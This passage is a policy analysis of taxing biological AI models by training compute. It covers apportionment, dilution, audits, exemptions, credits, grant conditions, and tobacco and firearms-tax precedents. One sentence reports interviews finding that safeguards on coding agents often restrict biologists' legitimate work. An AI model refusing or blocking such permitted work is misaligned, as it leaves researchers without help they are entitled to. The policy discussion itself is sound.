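The line disappears if the government apportions the tax, charging the high rate only on the biological share of the run, as in the earlier example with viral data. With an ordinary rate of t, total compute of C, biological compute of C_bio and a multiplier of m, the bill is

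tax = t × (C + (m − 1) × C_bio)

The tax applies the ordinary rate to every operation and adds m − 1 times that rate for each biological operation. Filler doesn't change C_bio, so adding it no longer reduces the tax.

| | Original model | After 4% more training on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²³ | 6.24 × 10²³ |
| Biological compute (FLOP) | 3.06 × 10²³ | 3.06 × 10²³ |
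| Biological share | 51% | 49% |
| Tax if the multiplier covers the whole run of a "primarily" biological model | $6 million | $624,000 |
| Apportioned tax | $3.35 million | $3.38 million |

The apportioned bill is about $3.4 million either way, and the small increase is the ordinary tax on the filler. A developer can reduce the bill only by using less compute or training less on biological data.

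Apportionment also applies to the large general model. If 14% of its 10²⁵ FLOP is used on protein sequences, its developer owes $22.6 million instead of $10 million. A developer who saw little use for the sequences would replace them with more text to save the extra $12.6 million.

However, C_bio is much harder to check than C. Faivre and Cen say that officials must be able to verify a tax base from records or reporting. A cloud provider's records don't show how much of its compute a customer used on protein data. Only the developer's own records show that, so apportionment gives up one of the best reasons for taxing compute.

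### What apportionment misses

Under this formula, a very small amount of dangerous data adds almost nothing to the tax. Viral proteins make up 2% of the protein database UniProtKB, or roughly 5 million sequences. At Epoch AI's average sequence length, they would come to a billion tokens, which is 0.01% of the data for a model trained on ten trillion tokens. If that model took 10²⁵ FLOP, its ordinary tax would be $10 million, of which $1,000 would be for the compute used on viral data. A multiplier of 10 on that compute would add $9,000. To add $6 million, the multiplier would have to be about 6,000. A university group that used 10²² FLOP to train a model only on viral proteins would then owe $60 million.

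Synthetic data raises a different problem because it comes from a computer rather than an organism. The main public archive of experimentally measured protein structures has about 213,000 entries, according to Epoch AI, while two databases of AI-predicted structures have almost a billion between them. If the law covered only measurements from living things, developers could train on predictions at the ordinary rate. A broader law could cover anything that represents a biological molecule. Developers might then rewrite the same information as English sentences, and officials would have to decide whether a paragraph about a protein was biological data. Auditors could find known sequences by comparing a dataset with public databases, but a sequence generated by a model may not resemble any in those databases.

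Training in stages doesn't by itself prevent apportionment. If a developer spends 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on text and later 2 × 10²³ FLOP on proteins, the tax is $4 million whether officials treat this as one run or two. Problems arise when one stage takes place abroad or before the tax begins, or when another company carries it out and the rules for modifiers exempt it.

The order of the data may matter as well. xTrimoPGLM-100B's developers first trained it on a broad collection that included 1.1 billion sequences from environmental samples such as soil, then on a refined set with more high-quality data. If well-chosen data has more influence late in training, a short final stage could add a lot of capability, but the formula taxes every FLOP the same regardless of when in training it occurs.

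Merging is harder to tax because combining two models of the same design by averaging their parameters takes hardly any compute and no training data, so C and C_bio are both close to zero. The government loses little revenue if the developers of both original models have paid the tax. But if one of the models came from an untaxed foreign laboratory, the merged model gains that model's biological abilities without anyone having paid tax on them.

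Cyber models would be harder to apportion than biological ones. Protein sequences are at least easy to recognise, as long strings written in an alphabet of 20 letters, whereas code that exploits a software flaw looks much like other code. Leaked passwords, like those used to train PassGAN, are an exception. For most other cyber data, two honest auditors could easily reach very different figures for the hazardous share.

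### Pipe tobacco and large cigars

The United States has already taxed near-identical products at very different rates. Until 2009, it taxed pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco, which smokers make into cigarettes, at the same rate. That year, Congress raised tobacco taxes in a law on children's health insurance and set the rate on roll-your-own tobacco at nearly nine times the rate on pipe tobacco, close to the multiplier of 10 in the examples above.

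The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the results. The monthly sales in the table come from its *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), and the current rates for loose tobacco come from its *Tobacco Taxes* (2025).

| Product | Federal tax from April 2009 | Sales in January 2009 | Sales in September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco | $24.78 per pound | about 2 million pounds | 315,000 pounds |
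| Pipe tobacco | $2.83 per pound | about 240,000 pounds | over 3 million pounds |
| Small cigars | $50.33 per thousand | about 430 million | 60 million |
| Large cigars | 52.75% of the maker's price, up to about 40 cents each | 411 million | over 1 billion |

American tax law distinguishes pipe tobacco from roll-your-own tobacco by its appearance, type, packaging and labelling, and by how customers are likely to use it. Manufacturers could therefore sell much the same tobacco under a different label, and one expert told GAO that the labels seemed to change "overnight".

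The definitions of small and large cigars were much clearer. A small cigar weighs no more than 3 pounds per thousand, and a large one weighs more. Manufacturers of cheap small cigars added slightly more tobacco, often kept the same packaging and design, and paid the tax on large cigars instead. On a thousand cigars that the manufacturer sold for $50, this cut the tax from $50.33 to $26.38. Anyone with a scale could apply this definition, but companies avoided the higher rate just as easily. When a threshold is precise, a company can work out exactly how much to change its product to avoid the tax, and it could do the same under a rule that a model is biological above 50%.

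GAO estimated that these shifts cost the government $615 million to $1.1 billion by September 2011, including $255 million to $492 million from the move to pipe tobacco. It allowed for the fall in sales that higher taxes would have caused anyway, but left out smokers who switched from factory-made cigarettes to cheaper products. By February 2014 the estimated loss had grown to $2.6 billion to $3.7 billion, according to International Business Times' *Tobacco Firms Exploit Legal Loopholes To Avoid Higher Taxes*.

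The government responded slowly. From June 2009 the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), which collects these taxes for the Treasury, required manufacturers to print "pipe tobacco" wherever the brand name appeared on a pack. Sales of pipe tobacco kept rising. TTB then asked the industry for a physical test. *Pipe Versus RYO Tobacco* (CStore Decisions, 2010) reported that the Pipe Tobacco Council, a trade group, proposed measuring the tobacco's sugar, its moisture, the width of its cut and the height of pressed pieces. Other companies disagreed about which tests to use, and some pointed out that a customer could grind wide-cut tobacco finer with a kitchen appliance.

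In 2012 TTB issued final rules without a physical test, saying that such a test needed separate treatment. Tobacco Law Blog's *TTB Finalizes Regulations on Pipe Tobacco and Processed Tobacco* (2012) mentions one clarification, that cigarette papers in a package of "pipe tobacco" suggest the tobacco isn't for a pipe.

Meanwhile, shops had installed machines, at about $30,000 each, that let customers make a carton of cigarettes in under ten minutes. At least one owner told TTB that he wasn't a manufacturer because he only sold materials and provided the machine. He also said that the machine used pipe tobacco. The tax on half a pound of tobacco was $12.39 if it was classed as roll-your-own but only about $1.40 if it was classed as pipe tobacco.

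TTB ruled in September 2010 that such shops were manufacturers. A company that made the machines sued, and a federal judge blocked the ruling in December. More shops installed machines while the case went on. In July 2012 Congress passed a law under which anyone who commercially provides such a machine in a shop is a manufacturer and owes the tax (TTB, *Notice on Roll-Your-Own Cigarette Machines*, 2012). An appeals court lifted the injunction the following month, holding that the new law had settled the question.

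Under this solution, the shop owed tax on the cigarettes its machine made, however the tobacco was labeled, so the tax didn't depend on the definition of pipe tobacco. It did not cover people who roll pipe tobacco by hand. Roll-your-own tobacco fell from 78% of the combined market for roll-your-own and pipe tobacco in 2008 to 5% in the 2024 budget year. GAO had recommended that Congress consider equal tax rates on the two, which it estimates would raise at least another $1.5 billion over five years, but Congress had not adopted them by July 2025.

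The tobacco case may overstate how far AI developers would go to avoid tax, because smokers were very sensitive to price and pipe tobacco was a close substitute for what they had been buying. A university group that cares about its reputation might not add filler to a protein model just to save tax. But such dilution would damage an AI tax more than relabelling damaged the tobacco tax, because the government would lose the money and the model would keep the dangerous ability that justified the higher rate. Having few taxpayers wouldn't necessarily make avoidance easier to stop. In 2014 only 17 American companies reported making small cigars, and Treasury officials told GAO that they had no authority to recover tax from manufacturers who had lawfully changed their product.

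### Classifying models by their output

A tax on AI models could also depend on what the models generate. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines already classify models partly this way. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather normally does not count as general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

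Most biological models probably fall outside the general-purpose category too. xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeds 10²³ FLOP, but it produces protein sequences, which are strings of letters, not language in the ordinary sense. Peppin and colleagues describe models that generate proteins from prompts in ordinary English. Those would probably also fall outside, since the European rule depends on the output, not the prompt. The Commission allows for exceptional models that are general-purpose without meeting the rule, but a model that only handles proteins is unlikely to be one.

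The European rule would probably cover Galactica, because it writes text, and miss xTrimoPGLM-100B. The Biden order covered xTrimoPGLM-100B and probably missed Galactica. Each result fits the purpose of its rule. The Commission wanted to identify models that can do many different things, while the order was meant to identify models that might be dangerous in biology.

An output test helps a tax authority because officials can run the model without seeing its training data. But a higher rate for any model that can print a protein sequence would apply to every chatbot, since a chatbot can print any string of letters. The test would have to measure the quality of the sequences. Faivre and Cen consider tax rules based on benchmarks fragile, because firms may satisfy the formal test while barely changing the risk.

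Some risky models score designs rather than generate them. A model that predicts viral fitness might take in a sequence and return a single number. That output looks harmless, but a user could feed the model thousands of mutated sequences and keep those with the highest scores. A developer could exploit this by removing the part of a model that writes sequences and publishing the part that scores them.

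### Settling disputes

A tax authority could issue an advance ruling on a developer's rate before training starts. American customs officials already do this for importers, who can get a binding ruling on a product's classification before it arrives. A developer could submit the model's planned size, a list of datasets and the number of passes through each. The ruling would hold as long as the finished run stayed close to the plan.

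Developers often change the mix of data during training, so the ruling would need to allow some deviation. This is far easier with apportionment. For a model of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a change of two percentage points in the biological share alters the apportioned tax by $108,000, but could alter the tax under a 50% rule by $5.4 million.

The law could also let officials ignore any data that a developer added mainly to save tax. American courts already disregard some transactions that have no real purpose apart from a tax saving. But a developer could reply that the encyclopedia articles help the model follow instructions in English, and this might be true. To test the claim, someone would have to train the model again without the articles.

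When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The Pipe Tobacco Council suggested a rebuttable presumption, under which officials assume a product belongs in a certain category unless the company proves otherwise. A government could similarly presume that all training data is hazardous until the developer documents it. The large general model with 14% protein data would then owe $100 million without good records and $22.6 million with them. Its developer would keep records, but a small laboratory that had lost track of an old dataset could face a ruinous tax bill for harmless data.

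Faivre and Cen suggest relying on companies' own marketing. A company that sells a product as AI could hardly tell the tax authority that it isn't, and hiding what the product does could hurt sales. This might work for a company that sells protein-design software to drug makers. It would work less well for a free model, whose developer loses no sales by describing it as a general research tool. Users could still recognize the model's purpose, as smokers did with the new bags of pipe tobacco.

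Auditors would also need access to the training data, which may include licensed databases, patients' genomes or restricted data about pathogens. The auditors could examine it on the developer's premises instead of taking copies. A random sample of about 10,000 equally sized pieces of data is enough to distinguish a dataset that is 51% biological from one that is 50% biological, at the 95% confidence level. But if one piece in 10,000 is hazardous, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing none, so auditors looking for a small hazardous subset would have to search the entire dataset.

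Auditors would also have to check that the developer had trained the model on the data it showed them. If the developer saved copies of the model during training, auditors could start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data, and check whether the result was close to the next copy. Repeating a few stretches would probably expose a developer who had lied about half of the data, but it could easily miss a short stage of training on viral sequences unless the auditors happened to pick that stretch.

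Appeals would take a long time. According to GAO, when tobacco companies claim refunds of import taxes, customs officials take about a year to classify and value the goods and check what the company paid, and the company then has 180 days to protest. The dispute over cigarette machines lasted nearly two years. A developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, so a government that won its case after two years would collect the tax but couldn't withdraw the published model.

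The tax could still deter developers who expected to lose a dispute. But if a developer thinks it has only a 40% chance of owing an extra $6 million, the expected cost is $2.4 million, so a rate that officials had set correctly would in effect be too low. Cautious universities might instead drop a harmless project to avoid the risk of a lawsuit. Someone who disputes an American excise tax usually has to pay it first and then sue for a refund, which a large company can afford more easily than a university laboratory can.

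Published decisions would reduce this uncertainty, because later developers could see how officials had treated similar models. But the highest category would have so few models that it would be hard to publish anything without identifying the taxpayer. The Treasury withheld its figures for pipe tobacco imports in 2018 and 2020 from GAO to protect taxpayer privacy. Even if a tax ruling left out the developer's name, anyone who followed the field could identify a protein model with 100 billion parameters from its size alone.

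## Whether small developers should be exempt

A university laboratory could spend nearly as much as a frontier company on documenting a dataset and defending its classification, although the laboratory's tax may be thousands of times smaller. Many tax laws address this problem with a de minimis exemption for taxpayers or transactions below a set size. In an AI tax, such an exemption would cover nearly everyone who makes biological models.

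### Why taxes leave small payers alone

In 2016, New Zealand collected no tax on an imported parcel if the duty and sales tax came to less than NZ$60. At a sales tax of 15%, that spared goods worth less than $400. The customs service said that collecting smaller sums would cost more than it brought in. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, shows what this reasoning implies. To raise the most revenue after administrative costs, the threshold should equal the administrative cost per parcel divided by the tax rate. (He doubts that New Zealand really followed this rule. When the tax rate rose, the government raised the limit from $50 to $60, which kept the threshold at $400 of goods, though a higher rate should have lowered it.)

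If processing a developer's return costs the tax authority $5,000, Creedy's formula exempts models below 5 × 10²¹ FLOP at the invented rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. But the formula leaves out the developer's compliance costs. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, weigh revenue against both the government's collection costs and businesses' compliance costs. Suppose compliance costs $20,000. A developer with a model of 10²² FLOP would then spend $20,000 to pay a tax of $10,000, and the government would spend another $5,000 to collect it. The tax covers these combined costs only for models of at least 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.

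Even that threshold is too low, because the tax itself only moves money from the developer to the government. Society gains only if the government puts the money to better use. Let T be the tax, A the administrative cost, C the compliance cost, and δ the value of a dollar in public hands compared with a dollar in private ones. If the tax doesn't discourage any useful activity, Creedy's version of the condition says that collection is worthwhile when δ × (T − A) is greater than T + C, or

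T > (δA + C) ÷ (δ − 1)

If a public dollar is worth $1.20, the tax has to exceed $130,000, which exempts everything below 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. AlphaFold 3 would only just be taxable. If a public dollar is worth $1.50, that minimum falls to $55,000. The result depends heavily on δ, which is a political judgement.

Brashares, Knittel and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Calculating the Optimal Small Business Exemption Threshold for a U.S. VAT* that a 10% value-added tax in the United States should exempt businesses with taxable sales below $200,000.

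### When the aim is to prevent harm

All this assumes that the tax is meant to raise revenue. The benefit of a corrective tax is the harm it prevents, and a developer who owes very little tax may still build a very dangerous model.

Suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOP has an expected cost to others of $6 million, and a safeguard would remove 80% of it. If a $10,000 compute tax has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading the developer to add the safeguard, it prevents $4,800 of expected harm, much less than the $25,000 cost of collecting the tax. If a $6 million hazard charge has a 50% chance of persuading the developer, it prevents $2.4 million of expected harm. An ordinary compute tax is therefore not worth collecting from small developers, even if some of their models are dangerous, but a large charge on the dangerous models might be.

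Filing requirements would also burden harmless developers. If the developers of 1,200 models each had to submit a return, the total cost would be $30 million. If 12 of those models had an expected outside cost of $6 million each, the tax would have to prevent 42% of their combined harm to cover the filing cost. If officials could first narrow the list to 100 models that included all 12, filing would cost $2.5 million, and the tax would have to prevent only 3.5% of the harm.

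### Firms that shrink to qualify

Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017) studies exemptions for firms that cause harm whether or not they are regulated. In the model, any firm that produces more than a set quantity must use a safer technology, which reduces but does not eliminate the harm from each unit. The technology adds a fixed cost and a cost per unit. The most efficient firms stay above the threshold and comply. Moderately efficient firms produce exactly the maximum exempt quantity, and some cut production sharply to do so. The least efficient firms produce less than that anyway.

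A firm that shrinks to escape regulation may cause more or less total harm. Suppose it makes 100 units under regulation and each causes $1 of harm. If it cuts production to 40 units and the harm per unit rises to $2, total harm falls from $100 to $80. If the harm per unit rises to $4, total harm rises to $160.

Kaplow found that high compliance costs don't necessarily justify a larger exemption. A firm on the margin is indifferent between complying and shrinking enough to be exempt, so its savings on compliance equal the profit it loses by producing less, and the only net effect is the change in harm. The best exemption can be zero no matter how high compliance costs are, partly because those costs discourage harmful production.

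This seems to contradict Keen and Mintz, but their simple rule assumes that firms' sizes are fixed, and Kaplow says that work on tax exemptions mostly addresses a different problem, the economic losses that taxation causes.

Training compute is the nearest equivalent in AI to a factory's output. Suppose that models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP must have a safeguard that removes 80% of expected harm, and that a developer cuts a planned run from 2 × 10²³ FLOP to 10²³ to avoid the rule. If harm is proportional to compute, the smaller, unprotected model is two and a half times as harmful as the larger, protected one. If harm only doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, the smaller model is about four times as harmful. Cutting compute would then reduce harm less than cutting a factory's output does.

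Kaplow's case against exemptions is also weaker for AI. In his model, every unit made with the same technology does the same harm, so a cost that discourages production always prevents some harm. Most biological AI models are probably close to harmless, and paperwork would discourage their developers as much as it would discourage the developers of dangerous ones.

There is some evidence that firms respond to exemptions. Kaplow cites research finding that American companies stayed small to avoid stricter financial reporting, and other research finding that production moved to small, rarely inspected plants and air quality worsened. Firms can also split. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The “Small Business” Exemption Distortion* recalls owners of scrap businesses who divided a growing firm in two, sometimes with a brother in charge of each half. This is an anecdote from a group that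 campaigns against regulation, but the incentive to split is clear.

### Who makes biological models

Universities produce most published biological models, but Epoch AI found that companies were much more prominent among the 72 models it classed as notable for reasons such as citations or the developer's reputation. Epoch AI could identify the organisations behind 865 models, and 249 of these were joint projects between organisations in different countries. A tax authority would have to decide which partner in such a project owed the tax, and it might have no power over some of the partners.

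Many of these developers build on other people's work. About one in five models in the database (253) are fine-tuned versions of existing models, and 58 of these start from the protein model ESM-2. The smallest training runs with known compute used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the tax on a run of that size would be 10 cents.

Few developers report any precautions. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards such as data filtering or access controls in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, though the most capable models tended to have more of them. In Epoch AI's larger database, the figure is 3.2%, or about 38 models, more than half of them frontier language models. The other 97% are not necessarily dangerous, since many do things that hardly require a safeguard, but an exemption would not mainly spare developers who have already taken precautions.

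Boltz-1 shows that a small team can develop an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* names three lead developers (two graduate students and a research affiliate), who worked with two professors. The team released the model with its training and fine-tuning code.

The project had a small staff but needed a lot of computing. Corso, one of the students, called it bigger in data, training and compute than anything the laboratory had done before. Ouyang explains in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that academic experiments in the field usually run on a handful of chips, so the team sought more from the US Department of Energy and later from a company, Genesis Therapeutics. A compute tax would have raised the question of who should pay. If a model like this took as much compute as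 AlphaFold 3, the tax would be $138,000, and students using borrowed chips might have no budget for it.

### The lines in current law

Illinois and California exempt small developers based on compute and revenue. Illinois has adopted California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and both states impose heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois also requires those larger developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first in the United States.

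A committee analysis from the California State Assembly in July 2025 proposed setting the state's revenue threshold at $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller startups. By September the threshold was $500 million. Smaller companies that train a frontier model still have some duties, but most of the law's requirements don't apply to them, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

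The compute line leaves out every known biological model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above the line will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But a purely biological model might not be covered even if it crossed the line, because California's law applies only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks (Mayer Brown, 2025).

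A revenue threshold would exempt companies that have plenty of money but few sales. A biotechnology startup could raise $400 million from investors and train a hazardous model while having no revenue. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Boltz-1 was developed, takes in several billion dollars a year, so a tax that exempts developers with revenue below $500 million might apply to Boltz-1's developers if tuition and grants counted as revenue. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which makes it harder for a company to qualify for an exemption by splitting itself up. But a similar rule would also count a university's whole revenue toward that of a tiny laboratory.

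California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

### Exempting harmless models instead of small ones

An exemption could instead depend on hazard bands. The table compares the three approaches for a hazard charge, using a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a revenue threshold of $500 million.

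| Model and developer | Exemption by compute | Exemption by revenue | Exemption by hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous model of 10²² FLOP, startup with no sales | Exempt | Exempt | Charged |
| Hazardous model of 10²² FLOP, large drug company | Exempt | Charged | Charged |
| Harmless model of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, rich university | Exempt | Charged if grants and fees count | Exempt |

Only the hazard exemption is right in every row, but it requires officials to know which models are hazardous. Officials can apply the other two exemptions with only a compute record or a set of accounts. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a developer can afford a lawyer, so a revenue exemption suits a law about audits and paperwork, but revenue is a very poor guide to what a protein model can do.

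Developers who can't pay damages have the least to fear from a lawsuit, which is a common reason for regulating them in advance. Yet Kaplow notes that the law often exempts the firms to which this reason applies best. A hazard charge would at least avoid making this problem worse.

### Registration without a bill

A government could exempt small developers from the tax but still ask them for information about their models. A short form might cover each model's purpose, training compute, main datasets, safeguards and release plans. If each form cost $500 to complete and process, registering 1,200 models would cost $600,000, compared with $30 million for full tax returns. Officials could then spend their time on the few dozen models that looked worrying.

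Registration alone would prevent little harm, because a developer could register and publish a dangerous model the same day. To prevent more, developers would have to register before release, and officials would need the power to ask for a delay. Illinois requires registration only from frontier developers, about whom the public already knows a good deal. The government would learn more from a register of small developers.

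The register would need a simple rule for adapted models. If every fine-tuned version had to be registered, a doctoral student might have to file several times in a month. Registration could instead be compulsory for adaptations that use pathogen data and voluntary for the rest. Officials would also have to keep parts of the register confidential, as they would with hazard bands.

### Credits for safeguards

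A credit would let developers subtract the cost of precautions from their tax. Kaplow (2013) makes a good theoretical argument for something similar in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions and Corrective Taxes*. He found that a government could get the best possible result by taxing output at a rate equal to the harm it causes, which would be lower for firms that use the safer technology. Firms could then choose whether to adopt the technology, and no exemption would be necessary. A developer faces this kind of choice if a safeguard would cut its hazard charge from $6 million to $1.2 million.

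The argument doesn't help with an ordinary compute tax. A developer who owes $10,000 in tax can't recover the full cost of a $20,000 safeguard through a credit unless the government pays out the difference. A small developer who is exempt from the tax would get nothing from the credit.

If every safeguard earned a credit, most of the money would probably go to frontier companies for precautions they already take. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but in very few others. Limiting the credit to small biological models would avoid rewarding those companies, though officials would still have to test whether the safeguards worked.

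### Conditions on grants and free computing

Public funders can influence academic developers before training starts. Boltz-1 had support from the National Science Foundation, a Defense Threat Reduction Agency programme and a project funded by Cancer Research UK and the US National Cancer Institute. A funder could require an applicant to assess the model's risks, leave out specified viral data, or use managed access if the finished model proved hazardous. The 2024 federal rule on buying synthetic DNA similarly attached conditions to research funding.

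Providers of free computing could set conditions too. The Department of Energy could have asked for a risk assessment before lending its chips to Boltz-1's developers. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers that could ask for the same assessment.

Requiring safeguards as a condition of research grants is probably the best way to reach most university groups, because funders already review their plans and can pay for the extra work. But scientists often decide to train a model halfway through a project, so the conditions would have to cover models that the original application didn't mention. Grant conditions wouldn't reach companies that train models with their own money, and an American funder can't set rules for a foreign group that it doesn't support.

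Several funders with different rules could be worse than one tax. A group funded from two countries might need two risk assessments of the same model. To avoid this, funders would have to agree on a common form.

### The cost to public-interest science

Researchers can reasonably object that a tax would fall on people trying to make useful science available to everyone. Boltz-1's developers built an open alternative to AlphaFold 3 partly so that companies could use it for drug development. Jonathan Weissman, a biologist at the developers' university who did not work on Boltz-1, expects it to lead to a wave of discoveries. A tax that stopped such a project would hurt many people besides its developers.

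Interviews in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that safeguards on coding agents often restrict biologists' legitimate work. A forum post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, argues that academic researchers may resist closed models but be more willing than companies to adopt a culture of responsibility. If so, taxing them might reduce that willingness.

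The usual argument against exempting non-profit developers is that a virus does the same damage whether a charity or a company built the model used to design it. This is a good argument against exempting all of them, especially since universities make most of the models in question. A company could also pay a university to train a hazardous model, then use it without owing any tax.

But the reply doesn't justify an ordinary compute tax on publicly funded science. If a university pays a $10,000 federal tax from a federal grant, the money returns to the government, while the university and the tax authority spend $25,000 on the process. The researchers are right about this case, but their objection is weaker for a model with a specific, well-documented danger. A funder could pay for a safeguard for such a model, and the charge could apply only to developers who refuse to use one.

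### What the government would need to measure

No one seems to have measured what an AI tax would cost small developers, and the $20,000 figure is only an illustration. A government could ask 50 laboratories and startups to complete a trial return and record the hours they spent on it. The trial should separate the time spent setting up records, which a developer does once, from the time spent on each later return. It should also compare a plain compute tax, for which a cloud provider's bill might be enough documentation, with a differentiated tax that requires a breakdown of the training data.

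Epoch AI's count of models is a good starting point for estimating the number of developers, but one group may release several models. Officials would need to know how many groups train models in each range of compute, how many belong to universities, and how many work on pathogens. A survey would miss most secret projects, and companies may not want to describe models they use only in-house.

How developers would respond is the hardest thing to measure. A funder could randomly offer half of its applicants $20,000 for safeguards and compare how the two halves behave. If 5% of applicants would add a safeguard without the money and 30% with it, about 35 applicants in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. A similar experiment could test whether a registration form alone makes developers more careful.

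Changes in these numbers could easily reverse the decision. If the combined cost of a return were $2,500 instead of $25,000, full returns for 1,200 models would cost $3 million, and the tax would need to prevent only about 4% of the harm from the 12 dangerous models in the earlier example. If only one of the 1,200 were dangerous, the tax would have to prevent half of that model's harm even at the lower cost, and registration would look better.

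## When a differentiated tax becomes regulation by category

A register of developers who owe no tax is regulation, even if a tax authority keeps it. A higher tax on dangerous models is harder to classify, because a government can use a tax to do most of what a licensing law does.

A charge still works as a tax if a developer can lawfully pay it and go ahead, the bill depends on something the developer can change, and officials don't have to judge how dangerous each model is. It becomes regulation if the rate amounts to a ban, the bill depends on an official's finding about what a model contains or can do, or registration influences developers more than the payment does.

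### Applying the tests

Whether a tax amounts to a ban depends on how much the model is worth to the developer who most wants to build it. If that developer values the model at $10 million, it might pay a $6 million tax but not a $20 million one. A high rate isn't necessarily a disguised ban, though. If the expected harm to others is $20 million, a corrective tax should stop this developer, and someone with a $30 million use for the model could still pay. If the rate is far above any honest estimate of the harm, the government probably chose it so that nobody would pay.

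All taxes require officials to establish facts. Anyone with the right records can check how many FLOP a training run used, but two experts may disagree about whether a protein model is dangerous. The Danish pesticide tax depends on hazard scores, but it could rely on toxicity data, and no comparable data exist for AI models.

The duties developers would still have if the tax rate fell to zero would show whether the regulation comes mainly from registration or from the tax. The United States recently cut its tax on some guns to zero.

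### Taxing gangsters' weapons

In 1934 Congress wanted to restrict weapons linked to Prohibition-era gangsters, but the Constitution limited its power to regulate gun sales within a state. It passed the National Firearms Act, which taxed the weapons instead. For most of the law's history, the tax on making or transferring a machine gun, short-barreled rifle, short-barreled shotgun or silencer was $200, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of August 2026. In 1934, $200 was worth about $5,000 in today's money. The tax on transferring a weapon in a catch-all category, which includes pen guns, was only $5. The law did not cover most ordinary pistols and rifles.

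The tax came with a federal registry. A buyer had to submit fingerprints, a photograph and a detailed description of the weapon, notify the local police, and wait for approval, which could take weeks. Breaking the rules was punishable by up to ten years in prison.

The Supreme Court upheld the law's separate annual tax on gun dealers in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), and later courts relied on the decision to uphold the whole scheme. The Court declined to look for hidden motives behind a tax that raised some revenue, and it accepted the registration rules as an aid to collecting that revenue.

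A constitutional tax can still be close to a ban. A federal appeals court later said that Congress had explicitly intended to tax these weapons out of existence. But Congress never raised the $200 tax, and inflation reduced its real value by about 96%, so a tax that was prohibitive in 1934 was a modest fee by 2025, though the paperwork remained demanding. The Trace's *Major Parts of the 1934 National Firearms Act Have Been Suspended* cites the most recent federal figures, which show about 6.9 million registered silencers and 1.2 million short-barreled rifles.

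The California Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states called the registration system the law's "load-bearing wall". They had reason to stress its importance because they were opposing a change to the registration rules, but the fall in the tax's real value supports their claim.

As the price of compute falls, a fixed tax per FLOP could go from a moderate charge to a near-ban without anyone voting to raise it. At the invented rate and a multiplier of 10, the tax on xTrimoPGLM-100B would about equal the cost of its compute. If the price of compute then halved twice, the tax would be four times the compute cost.

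### Registration after the tax fell to zero

In July 2025 Congress cut the tax on making and transferring silencers, short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns and the catch-all category "any other weapons" to zero, starting in January 2026. It kept the $200 tax on machine guns and on "destructive devices" such as grenades. The registration rules stayed in force for all of them.

This odd result arose because Congress passed the bill through budget reconciliation, the simple-majority procedure for tax law. An earlier version would have removed silencers and short-barreled guns from the Act altogether. According to *Federal Judge Strikes Down NFA Registration for Suppressors and SBRs*, an article on a website for gun owners, the Senate's parliamentarian found that this broke the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions that are not sufficiently fiscal out of such bills. Congress therefore had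 to drop the deregulation but could keep the tax cut.

Gun groups and companies sued on the day the president signed the bill, and 15 states joined them. On 5 August 2026 Judge James Wesley Hendrix ruled in their favour. He held that a tax must raise at least some revenue, so Congress's taxing power could no longer support registration rules that had helped collect the $200 tax.

The government replied that registration still helped it collect a different tax, the $500 or $1,000 that gun businesses pay each year. The judge found the connection too weak. In 2025 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) rejected 691 applications over problems with the business tax, while people transferred nearly 2.2 million weapons covered by the Act. He also repeated the plaintiffs' example that, on the government's theory, Congress could tax grocers $1 a year and then demand fingerprints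 from anyone who wanted to possess broccoli.

The government also argued that Congress could require registration under its power to regulate interstate commerce. The judge refused to consider that power because he found no sign that Congress had relied on it in writing these rules. This part of the ruling is more debatable, since he accepted that Congress doesn't have to name the power it is using. Another judge might have been more willing to infer that Congress was relying on the commerce power.

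The Justice Department chose not to appeal, so no higher court will review the decision in this case (Krebs, 2026, *Not Seeking 'Revenge,’ DOJ Lets Current Over the Counter Suppressor Sales Go*). The court's order protected only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers, but on 9 October ATF stopped requiring approval or registration for these weapons anywhere in the country. According to National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations*, ATF described this as a choice about enforcement and did not concede that the ruling bound it beyond the plaintiffs. The Act is still law, and a later administration could enforce it again. Lickenbrock's *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (2026) reported that other challenges, including one in Missouri, were still pending in mid-August.

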